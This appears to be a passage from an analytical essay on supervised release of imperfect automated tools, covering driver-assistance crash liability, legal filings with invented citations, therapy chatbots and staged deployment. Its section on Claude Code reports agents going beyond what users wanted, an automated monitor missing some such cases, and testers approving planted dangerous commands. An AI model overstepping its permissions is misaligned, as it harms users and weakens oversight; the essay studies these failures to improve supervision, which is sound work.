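The Tesla that crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 is a much weaker case for the objection. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) says that the driver engaged FSD (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it went straight on at a T-junction and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila in her home. KPRC (2026) reported that the sheriff had announced a manslaughter charge against the driver.

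Research on complacency explains why drivers fail to correct the software's mistakes, but not why someone would floor the accelerator, as this driver appears to have done. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid". If he pressed the pedal deliberately because the car was too cautious for him, he deserves most of the blame, and a rule that shifted all of it to Tesla would be unjust.

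The Next Web also says that the finding clears Tesla's software, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The blame could divide differently if the driver did not press the pedal on purpose, which is possible if he had passed out, as he told police. It could also depend on what the car was still able to do. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) points out that in Benavides, pressing the accelerator overrode only the control of speed, while automatic steering, collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. The word "overridden" may therefore exaggerate how much control the car lost, although Tesla's newer software may work differently.

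Even if the car should have braked, Tesla would have failed only to limit harm that the driver had started. That is a lesser fault than causing the harm, so a jury could give Tesla a smaller share of the blame than the 33% in Benavides. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, so a court may have to decide.

### Laws that move responsibility in advance

Lawsuits divide responsibility only after someone has been hurt. Legislators can instead decide beforehand who answers for the driving.

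Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator takes the matter up with the company that obtained the authorisation, and can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. It is also a crime for the company to hide or falsify safety information. The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. She must also take over if the car signals her to, and she becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover runs out.

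Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove a fault in the software before being paid.

The 2024 Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. The government aims to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027. The Act's protection for drivers applies only if nobody needs to watch the road in case the car makes a mistake. BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD (Supervised) do not qualify, so their drivers stay fully responsible. But the Act makes it an offence to market such features in a way likely to confuse people about whether they are self-driving.

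Some makers have accepted responsibility for Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz began selling one, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, at first only for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The company said it would take responsibility if the system failed while the customer was using it properly. A driver who ignores a request to take over can still be at fault. Makers are already liable for injuries that defective products cause, and German law makes the car's owner and insurer compensate victims in any case, which limits what the promise adds.

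| Situation | Who answers for how the car drives | Who compensates an injured bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 system in use | Driver | Driver or insurer, and the maker if a defect contributed |
| Level 3 system in use, Germany | Driver, mainly for failing to take over when required | Owner's insurer, which may recover from the maker |
| Authorised self-driving system in use, UK | Company that obtained the authorisation | Car's insurer, which may recover from the maker |

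A maker's willingness to accept liability is also evidence about its product. Mercedes made its promise for slow motorway traffic, where it was confident that the car didn't need constant supervision. A company that tells customers to supervise its product in all conditions and accepts no liability may just be legally cautious, but it hasn't shown buyers the same confidence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also covers supervised systems. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, six days before member states vote on Tesla's system. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Makers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce.

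Three of the directive's rules directly affect partially reliable tools. First, courts must consider foreseeable use when judging whether a product is defective, and the preamble says this includes some misuse, such as a machine's user losing concentration. Second, the maker remains fully liable to a victim even if a third party contributed to the damage. If defective software and an inattentive driver together injure a cyclist, she can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the driver. If the driver is also injured, his inattention can reduce his own claim. Third, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

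These rules would have helped people in the Benavides family's position. They don't apply to cars delivered to buyers before the deadline, and nobody yet knows what courts will count as a defect in software that its maker openly says needs supervision.

### Consent, existing duties and liability

Defenders of releasing imperfect tools under human supervision say that users choose the tool and benefit from it. Google employees who tried the company's motorway software in 2012 found their commutes less tiring, and an adult may reasonably accept some danger and some checking in return for an easier journey. This answers much of the complaint that users risk physical harm and do unpaid work, but only if the maker has described the tool honestly, and California found that Tesla had not done so.

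Consent does not answer the complaint on behalf of bystanders, because Herzberg, Benavides, Avila and Eastman had not agreed to anything. Publicised cases like these can't show how often bystanders are the victims, and ordinary drivers also kill people who haven't consented. The bystander's objection is therefore strongest if a driver using the software is more dangerous than the same driver without it. Studies of Level 2 systems have not settled whether that is true.

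Defenders can also say that drivers already bear these duties. A driver who uses cruise control has to watch the road and pays for the crash if she doesn't, and a Level 2 system formally adds no further duties. This is a good reply when the driver does something plainly dangerous, as the Texas driver appears to have done. It also explains why the Benavides jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver.

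But the driver's duty is harder to perform when the software steers, because people are worse at watching for rare failures than at driving, and the maker knows this when it designs the product. It is still reasonable to hold the maker responsible, along with the driver, for lapses that its design makes predictable. Ford's monitoring, for example, rated the San Antonio driver as attentive while he was barely looking at the road.

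Governments can make the maker liable without delaying release, which is the most practical reply to the complaint about blame. The EU directive does part of this for supervised systems. Maker liability weakens the complaint considerably, since the maker would pay for more of the crashes involving a system it profits from. Some liability should stay with drivers, who might otherwise watch the road even less. Marquette Law School welcomes the prosecution in Texas partly because the Benavides driver had faced such light consequences.

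Greater liability could still delay some releases, including some that should go ahead. Suppose a supervised system causes 50 crashes a year and prevents 80. If its maker must pay for the 50 and earns nothing for the 80, it may withdraw the system even though the system makes the roads safer. Lower insurance premiums could pass some of the benefit, but probably not all, to customers, who would then pay more for the system. The three attorneys general have a valid but limited point, because researchers have yet to show that Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than they cause.

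Shifting liability to the maker also does not change who is physically harmed. Damages compensate a victim's family, but they protect other people only if the prospect of paying leads the maker to improve the software or the monitoring. That incentive is weak if crashes like the one in New Jersey are recorded as ordinary driver error.

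## Whether the driving example fits other kinds of work

Most of the evidence on how people supervise an imperfect tool in daily life comes from cars. Designers of other AI tools have also used driving as a model, usually to argue that people should give a tool more independence in stages, as it proves reliable.

In *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) sort the uses of language models in therapy into three stages, which they compare to how scholars classify self-driving vehicles. An assistive model does small jobs, such as asking a patient about symptoms. A collaborative model suggests treatments for a therapist to review. A fully autonomous model would assess patients and deliver a course of therapy with no clinician directly overseeing it. Stade and colleagues don't assume that therapy should reach the autonomous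 stage, and doubt whether such a model will ever be safe enough.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, are more confident about where the stages lead. They want AI agents to begin by advising people, then share the work, act alone in restricted settings under human review, and finally act independently within policies that people set, with evidence of safety required at each step. They say this reflects "the same progression that made autonomous driving successful". The history doesn't support that claim, because Waymo, which has the strongest published safety record, gave up driver assistance after Google's 2012 trial and never sold the public a car that needed a driver's supervision. The same researchers repeat the comparison in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) and apply their stages to an agent that answers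 customers' emails, but only as an illustration.

The case for stages can be made without the driving example. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a similar sequence for software agents, in which the agent at first only proposes actions, then acts with human approval at important points, and later acts alone within limited permissions. Part of the reason for stages is that errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming that every step has to be right, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. Human checkpoints could raise that figure a lot, but only if the reviewers notice the errors, and their chances of doing so vary with the kind of work.

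### Six features of the work

The most obvious difference is how much time people have to check the software. A driver may have a second or two to correct it, while a lawyer can leave a draft until the next morning. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before she relies on it. It also matters whether an error can be undone. A programmer can undo a bad change by restoring yesterday's version of the file, which isn't possible with a fatal crash.

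Checking also has to cost less than doing the work unaided, or there is little point in using the tool. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this trade-off. Let W be the cost of doing a task yourself, A the cost of having the tool do it, and V the cost of checking the result. As before, e is the tool's error rate and d the detection rate, and you redo the work whenever you catch an error. In this simplified version, using the tool saves effort if

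A + V + e·d·W < W

Suppose a legal memo takes ten hours to write by hand and one hour with a tool that gets 20% of memos wrong, and a check catches 90% of the bad ones. Redoing those by hand adds an average of 1.8 hours per memo (0.2 × 0.9 × 10), so the tool saves time as long as the check takes less than 7.2 hours. But the lawyer would save the most time by not checking, since each memo would then take one hour. This calculation includes only her own time, and the errors she misses may harm her client far more than they harm her.

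A driver gains much less. Supervising the car takes exactly as long as driving it, so the benefit is a less tiring journey.

The remaining features are whether the overseer can see the errors, how many outputs she has to check, and who is exposed to the errors without consenting. The table scores five kinds of work by how well each feature suits supervised release.

| Feature | Motorway driving | Reading mammograms | Legal brief | Therapy chatbot, user alone | Coding agent |
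|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Poor: seconds | Good: the scan can wait | Good: hours or days before filing | Poor: the user reads the reply at once | Fair: the agent waits, but the user is in a hurry |
| Undoing an error | Poor | Fair: a later scan may find a missed cancer, but treatment starts late | Fair: a lawyer can correct a filing until the court relies on it | Poor: self-harm may be irreversible | Fair: edits are reversible, but leaks are not |
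| Cost of checking against doing the work | Poor: the same time | Poor: a proper check means reading the scan | Good for invented cases, poor for weak arguments | Poor: the user would need a therapist | Good for single commands, fair for long programs |
| Visibility of errors | Fair: a red light is visible, but a blinded camera is not | Fair: some cancers are hard for anyone to see | Good for invented cases, poor for weak arguments | Poor: bad advice can feel helpful | Fair: some harmful commands look routine |
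| Number of outputs | Poor: constant watching | Poor: many scans, few cancers | Good: a few dozen citations | Good: one conversation | Poor: dozens or hundreds of requests a day |
| People exposed without consent | Poor: other road users | Good: the clinic can ask patients | Poor: opponents and courts | Fair: mostly the user, who may be in distress | Fair: colleagues and customers |

These are rough judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake, because one bad feature can outweigh several good ones. Mammography scores poorly on two features, yet AI-supported reading did well in the MASAI trial. The legal brief has some of the best scores, so we might expect lawyers to be among the most reliable overseers.

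### Invented cases in legal filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers can now easily avoid this mistake. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free website that shows whether a cited case exists, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

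Lawyers and others have nevertheless kept citing invented cases in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide as of 23 November 2026. More than half are from 2026, since *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 cases listed earlier in the autumn were from that year.

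The number of recorded cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered". He may be right, given how many documents lawyers file, but the database can't include invented cases that no court noticed.

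Most of the people in the database were representing themselves. They are poor examples of professional oversight because they often have no access to commercial legal databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. But Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, who have a duty to check what they file.

Sanctions vary widely. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) breaks down the American cases in the database as of 27 July.

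| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases recorded | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a fine or other monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Monetary sanctions of $1,000 to $5,000, the commonest range | 37 | 26 |
| Monetary sanctions above $50,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Referrals for professional discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The percentages understate the risk to lawyers because they include people representing themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on them. Some penalties have been severe. A federal judge in New York ended a case over one lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*), and a court in Florida awarded more than $85,000 in legal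 fees (UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*).

Some lawyers skip this easy check because they don't know they need it. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found many who had not understood that AI tools can be inaccurate. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Most American law practices are small, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers check less often, but they have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

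Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he deleted only the quotation marks and didn't correct what the filing wrongly said about the cases. A judge made him pay $2,500. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes another lawyer who kept failing to check citations after the other side had exposed the false ones.

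Lawyers often blame a lack of time, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) cite several who gave courts this excuse in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They also show how a lawyer could come to trust a tool that still makes serious errors. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented or misidentified about 25% of its cases. The rate was only 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, but 6.57% for the newer GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

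At the GPT-4o rate, 78% of briefs with 20 citations would contain no invented case, if errors are independent. A lawyer who checked her first few briefs might easily find nothing wrong and stop checking, as research on complacency would predict. If she then files a brief that cites an invented case, her opponent and the court have to spend time looking for it, and her client may lose the argument.

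Some firms have a second lawyer who is supposed to catch such errors but may have no real chance to. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for the errors anyway, and the judge found that he too had broken the rules of professional conduct.

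The same thing happens in science, where readers can also look up any reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references and finds that journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of them.

Software could do this checking, since looking up a citation requires little judgement. It is worse at judging whether a real case supports the argument. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and had AI agents look for them. The best agent, using GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score suggests that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It reliably spotted cases that didn't exist but caught 52.8% of wrong page references, its weakest category.

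Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these errors. As models stop inventing cases, more of the remaining errors will be like these, and checking a brief will take nearly as much work as writing it.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

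Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before most of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

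An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Testers caught only six that the check had missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells this product and ran the study. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, so programmers protecting their own company's data might do better. But many users had already given up on reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had set up standing approvals, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command.

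On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Most file edits within a project go ahead without a check, because programmers can undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. The check focuses on actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand.

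Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to use, and a model graded the harm.

The automated check is itself only partly reliable. In the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every command carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

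Users are more critical of the agent's plans and reject 39% of them. Some rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people read a plan before approving it. Programmers may therefore use their attention better by judging the plan and the finished program, and letting software screen the hundreds of commands in between. This would still be supervised release, but one person would no longer have to catch every error.

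### A therapist with drafts and a user alone

A therapist who reviews an AI tool's suggestions has advantages over a driver. She can read a suggested exercise between sessions, compare it with what she knows about the patient, and discard it before the patient sees it. But Stade and colleagues warn that she may not have time for this. Careful review could take so long that the tool saves her no time, and if she rushes, patients could receive treatment that no therapist has properly assessed.

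A therapist may review even an assistive tool's output too late. Stade and colleagues count a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms as low-risk, but a patient may tell it that he is thinking of suicide. If the therapist reads the transcript the next day, she can't change the reply he received. The stages, like the levels of driving automation, describe who does which part of the work rather than how dangerous a mistake would be.

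People also use therapy chatbots without a clinician, so the only person who can notice a bad reply is the user it could harm. A driver knows how to drive and can see when the car leaves its lane, but a depressed user may not know what good treatment looks like. If the chatbot agrees that his situation is hopeless, his illness may make the reply seem accurate. He could find the conversation comforting and return every day while getting worse. Stade and colleagues therefore reject engagement as a measure of whether a tool works.

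Calling this supervised release is misleading, even if the chatbot carries a warning to check its advice. In practice the tool works unsupervised, so its developer should have to show that it is safe without an overseer. Software that brings in a human when a user mentions suicide would help, but, like a Level 3 car, it can hand over only if it detects the danger.

The best argument for allowing such chatbots anyway is that many users have no therapist. Stade and colleagues say that language models could help relieve the shortage of mental health care. For someone on a long waiting list, the alternative is no treatment, so a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement. That is a reason to test chatbots against no treatment as well as against standard therapy, but the user would still not be a competent overseer.

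### Better and worse than a car

The strongest reasons to think supervision can work better elsewhere than in a car are that other work often allows more time and its mistakes can often be reversed. These advantages matter mainly because they let other people and software check the work too, and less because they give one overseer longer to think. A court, for instance, could run every filing through a citation checker before a judge reads it. In the last second before a crash, only software such as automatic emergency braking is fast enough to help.

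Making work easy to check helps as well, but the legal cases show that people will skip even a very easy check if they are busy and expect to find nothing. Drivers have a stronger personal reason to check than lawyers do, because a driver who fails to supervise the car may be hurt in a crash. A lawyer who fails to check a brief usually risks a few thousand dollars, while her client risks the whole case.

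Human supervision is harder to defend than it is in driving when the overseer can't recognise a bad output or has hundreds of outputs to approve. Software can reduce the number of permission requests a programmer has to review. But the user of a therapy chatbot can't recognise a bad reply, and more time or fewer replies wouldn't solve that.

Failures are also harder to learn from when nobody can identify them. A crash is hard to overlook, even if investigators later disagree about its cause. But if a patient slowly gets worse over months of talking to a chatbot, neither he nor the developer may ever know whether the chatbot contributed, so the developer could keep believing that users are supervising the chatbot well.

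## Conditions for releasing a tool in stages

Some people take a middle position between releasing an imperfect tool now and waiting for a better one. They accept supervised release if the developer shows that the supervision works and widens the tool's use only as the evidence improves. The developer can test how well people supervise the tool rather than assume they do it well. In practice, this position requires the developer to meet five conditions.

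1. The tool first runs in shadow mode, where its mistakes harm nobody.
2. Its first real use is in a restricted setting.
3. Someone measures what share of its errors the overseers catch.
4. The developer decides in advance what evidence would justify wider use.
5. The developer also decides in advance what would make it cut back or stop.

### Shadow mode and a restricted start

Shadow mode is useful for updates as well as new tools. For robots and similar systems, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes running a new version in shadow mode alongside the current one. The new version can become eligible for real use only after engineers have compared the two.

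By the rule of three, 300 shadow cases without a serious error show with 95% confidence that the tool makes such errors in no more than about 1% of cases. With 3,000 error-free cases, the limit falls to 0.1%. But a tool that makes serious errors in 1% of cases still has a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without one. If its developer restarts the count after every failure, the tool will eventually pass. The developer therefore has to set the number of cases beforehand and report every attempt.

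A restricted setting limits the damage from errors that shadow mode didn't reveal. If the overseer misses a serious error in 2% of a tool's outputs, that means one missed error a week in a pilot with 50 weekly cases, compared with 100 in a full release with 5,000.

*How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) sets out Recidiviz's stages for releasing a tool that transcribes officers' meetings with the people they supervise and organises the important information. Recidiviz is an American non-profit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole. An invented detail in the tool's records could affect someone's housing or liberty.

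| Stage | Officers giving feedback | Recidiviz's review of the outputs | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2, with Recidiviz present | People review all of them within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2 | Up to 5, working independently | People review all of them, and so does an AI model | 50 meetings |
| 3 | Up to 10, with full caseloads | People review 10%, including all that have been flagged | 200 meetings |
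| 4, general release | Up to 20 | People review a sample, and an AI model reviews all of them | None |

Reviewers grade an output BAD if it could lead to the wrong official response, for example by recording that a client uses drugs when he said he doesn't. They grade it PARTIAL if it contains a significant mistake that causes only inconvenience, such as giving a task to the wrong person. The tool advances only if the rates of BAD and PARTIAL outputs are below set limits, which get stricter at each stage. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a stage.

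Inagaki doesn't give the limits, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are, but the weekly caps let them estimate how much evidence each stage could provide. At 20 meetings a week, collecting 300 meetings takes 15 weeks, and a first month with no BAD outputs would rule out only a BAD rate above about 4%. In stage 3, Recidiviz could collect 3,000 meetings in 15 weeks, but its staff would read only about 300 of them. Checking a limit of 0.1% would then depend on the AI reviewer flagging every BAD output.

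Recidiviz's reviewers grade what the tool produced, so an error counts even if the officer would have caught it. This is a good way to measure the tool, but it doesn't measure how well officers catch errors, so someone has to test that separately.

### Planting errors to test the overseer

An organisation can test its overseers by inserting known errors into the tool's output and recording how many they catch. It has to remove any planted errors they miss before those errors can harm anyone.

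If overseers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the plausible range is about 46% to 72%. Catching 300 of 500 would narrow the range to about 56% to 64%. The organisation can combine the detection rate with the tool's serious error rate from shadow mode. If the tool makes serious errors in at most 1% of cases and overseers catch at least 46% of them, serious errors remain in at most 0.54% of cases.

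Errors planted to test reviewers have to be as hard to spot as real ones. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, so a company that planted only glaring errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

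Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one. If they had instead corrected every error they caught and made every correct rating they objected to wrong, the formula for residual error implies that their review would have helped only if the AI was wrong in more than about 19% of cases (0.10 ÷ 0.54).

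Few public tests measure how well people catch an AI tool's errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody has published one for the staff who review what AI monitors flag at leading AI companies. It proposes planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the staff. Anthropic has tested users of its coding agent, and only 13.6% of them rejected a planted dangerous command.

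Carmakers have a harder problem because they can't plant a dangerous error on a public road. They can use a simulator or a test track, but drivers there know that someone is watching and have little time to become complacent.

### Why caught errors must count against the tool

Evidence for removing a tool's overseer has to include the errors the overseer caught. Suppose a tool makes 40 serious errors in 1,000 cases and the overseer corrects 38 of them. Only two reach a patient, so the hospital records an error rate of 0.2%. If the hospital takes this as proof that the tool can work alone and removes the overseer, the rate rises to 4%.

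Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set a rule for when AI agents in professional work can advance. They calculate the share of outputs in each batch that needed human correction. An agent can advance in a particular skill only if this share is low enough and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person must also authorise the change. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) likewise makes promotion of an agent that repairs network faults depend on how often people override it.

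The requirement that corrections keep falling is a weak part of Weber and Taneja's rule. An agent whose quality never changes will often meet it by luck, while one that never needs correcting can't meet it.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. If we ignore corrections of outputs that were already right, the correction rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the detection rate:

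correction rate = e × d

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the reviewer corrects 8% of all cases. If this correction rate later falls to 2%, the tool may have improved until it is wrong in only 2.5% of cases, with the reviewer still catching 80% of errors, and it may deserve more freedom. But the same fall would occur if the tool had not improved and the reviewer now caught only 20% of its errors, in which case the tool needs a new reviewer.

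Planted errors can show whether reviewers make few corrections because the tool is accurate or because they miss its errors, since they separately measure d, the share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers correct 3% of outputs and catch 60% of planted errors, the tool is wrong in about 5% of cases (0.03 ÷ 0.60). With 50 planted errors, the uncertainty in d alone gives a range of about 4% to 6.5%. Weber and Taneja recommend such checks, but their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's output, mostly with another model as judge, and didn't test whether their rule for promotion works.

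### Rules for advancing and withdrawing

Three proposals put numbers on these decisions. *ARC* (2026) covers robots in institutions with vulnerable occupants, *Safe-SDL* (2026) covers laboratories where AI plans experiments that robots carry out, and *HAIF* (2026) covers teams that divide their work between people and AI.

| Proposal | Evidence needed to advance | What leads to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
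| *ARC* | 400 supervised hours at the site, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours | Suspension after a minor injury or near miss; revocation after an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person |
| *Safe-SDL* | Typically hundreds of operations without an incident | Return to a lower level after an incident, until staff have found the cause and checked the remedy |
| *HAIF* | At least 3, 5 and then 8 work cycles at successive levels, with errors below a limit and none critical | Immediate return after a critical error, after two cycles over the error limit, or when the team can't check the work properly |

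These numbers are suggestions, and *ARC* says that its own are not "empirically validated optima". Its limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needs interventions three times as often as the limit allows would still pass about 20% of the time by luck. To be 95% confident that a robot meets the limit, its owner would need to run it for 1,200 hours without any intervention.

A few hundred operations without an incident show only that the incident rate is no more than about 1%. That may be enough for a robot that fills test tubes, but it is far too little for one that handles a reaction that can explode. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how bad the worst likely error is.

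Under all three proposals, a tool advances slowly and is withdrawn quickly. This is usually sensible, because advancing a tool too early can injure people, while withdrawing it too early mostly causes inconvenience. But withdrawal can also do harm. Suppose a medical tool makes one critical error in 3,000 cases, and doctors without it make ten in the same number. The tool has a 63% chance of making at least one critical error in its first 3,000 cases. A hospital that permanently banned it after such an error would return patients to the more dangerous alternative. It would do better to suspend the tool briefly, look for the cause, and compare the tool's record with that of unaided doctors.

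A tool can be withdrawn only if people can still do the work themselves. A hospital that has replaced its second radiologists with a tool can't switch it off without leaving scans unread. Keeping skilled staff is therefore part of the safeguard, and their cost reduces what the tool saves.

*HAIF*'s last trigger is that the team has taken on so much work that nobody has time to check the tool. This is easy to overlook because the tool may be as accurate as ever. A drop in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch should lead to the same response.

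### Designs that keep people engaged

If overseers catch too few errors, the developer can improve the supervision instead of the tool. Mitchell and colleagues collected designs for doing this with AI agents and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's, or explains what her approval rests on |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent asks for approval only where judgement matters, and presents related actions together |
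| Monitoring of the oversight | The organisation plants errors, audits past decisions, and checks whether reviews are getting faster while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Users regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Roles | The reviewer has the right expertise, gains nothing from approving, and has no output target that discourages scrutiny |

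They recommend using several designs together, since some, such as breaks and planted errors, still work when the overseer's judgement has weakened. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. The evidence for individual designs varies widely.

Some Level 2 driving systems, called cooperative, stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while others stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one kind or the other, and showed them videos of a car overtaking a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving.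 The two groups gave similar answers about staying hands-free on an empty road.

The owners were stating their intentions and drove different makes of car, so the steering may not explain the whole gap. The comparison is fairer because each group included one make with hands-free driving and one without. Cooperative steering barely reduces convenience for the driver, but it can help only drivers who have noticed a hazard. BlueCruise has cooperative steering, and the driver in San Antonio still hit the stationary Honda because he was hardly looking at the road.

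A camera can detect a driver who is asleep or looking at her lap, and it causes an attentive driver little inconvenience beyond an occasional false alarm. But two recent IIHS studies found drivers neglecting the road despite monitoring and reminders. The BlueCruise crashes showed that how well monitoring works depends heavily on whether brief glances at the road reset the warning.

Having overseers record their own judgement before they see the tool's answer should reduce anchoring. The ScreenTrustCAD study kept its radiologists' readings separate from the AI's in this way and had good results, but it didn't test how much that step contributed. The step also slows work considerably. A doctor who handles 30 drafts a day and spends two minutes writing down her own view of each case loses an hour. Users may also resist, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems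 less when those systems reduce overreliance.

Planting errors among the tool's outputs measures reviewers' attention and might also improve it. People searching pictures of luggage missed far fewer targets when targets were common, so a reviewer who regularly finds errors may search more carefully. This is an inference from a different task, and planted errors could also make reviewers suspicious enough to reject good outputs. Planting one error for every 20 real cases adds about 5% to the reviewing work.

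Mackworth's wartime experiments support rotating watchkeepers after about half an hour, which requires enough staff to relieve one another. A driver alone in her car can only stop for a break. Alternating between work with and without AI is meant to preserve skill, but the evidence for it is weaker. Doctors at the four Polish clinics already did some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell, though the cause of the fall is disputed.

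A tool can abstain on doubtful cases, passing them to a person, and handle only the rest. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a chain for medicine in which cheaper models screen every case, a stronger model examines the suspicious ones, and a person reviews only those that remain risky or unresolved. The chain includes the stronger model because the cheaper ones may raise enough false alarms to overwhelm the reviewers.

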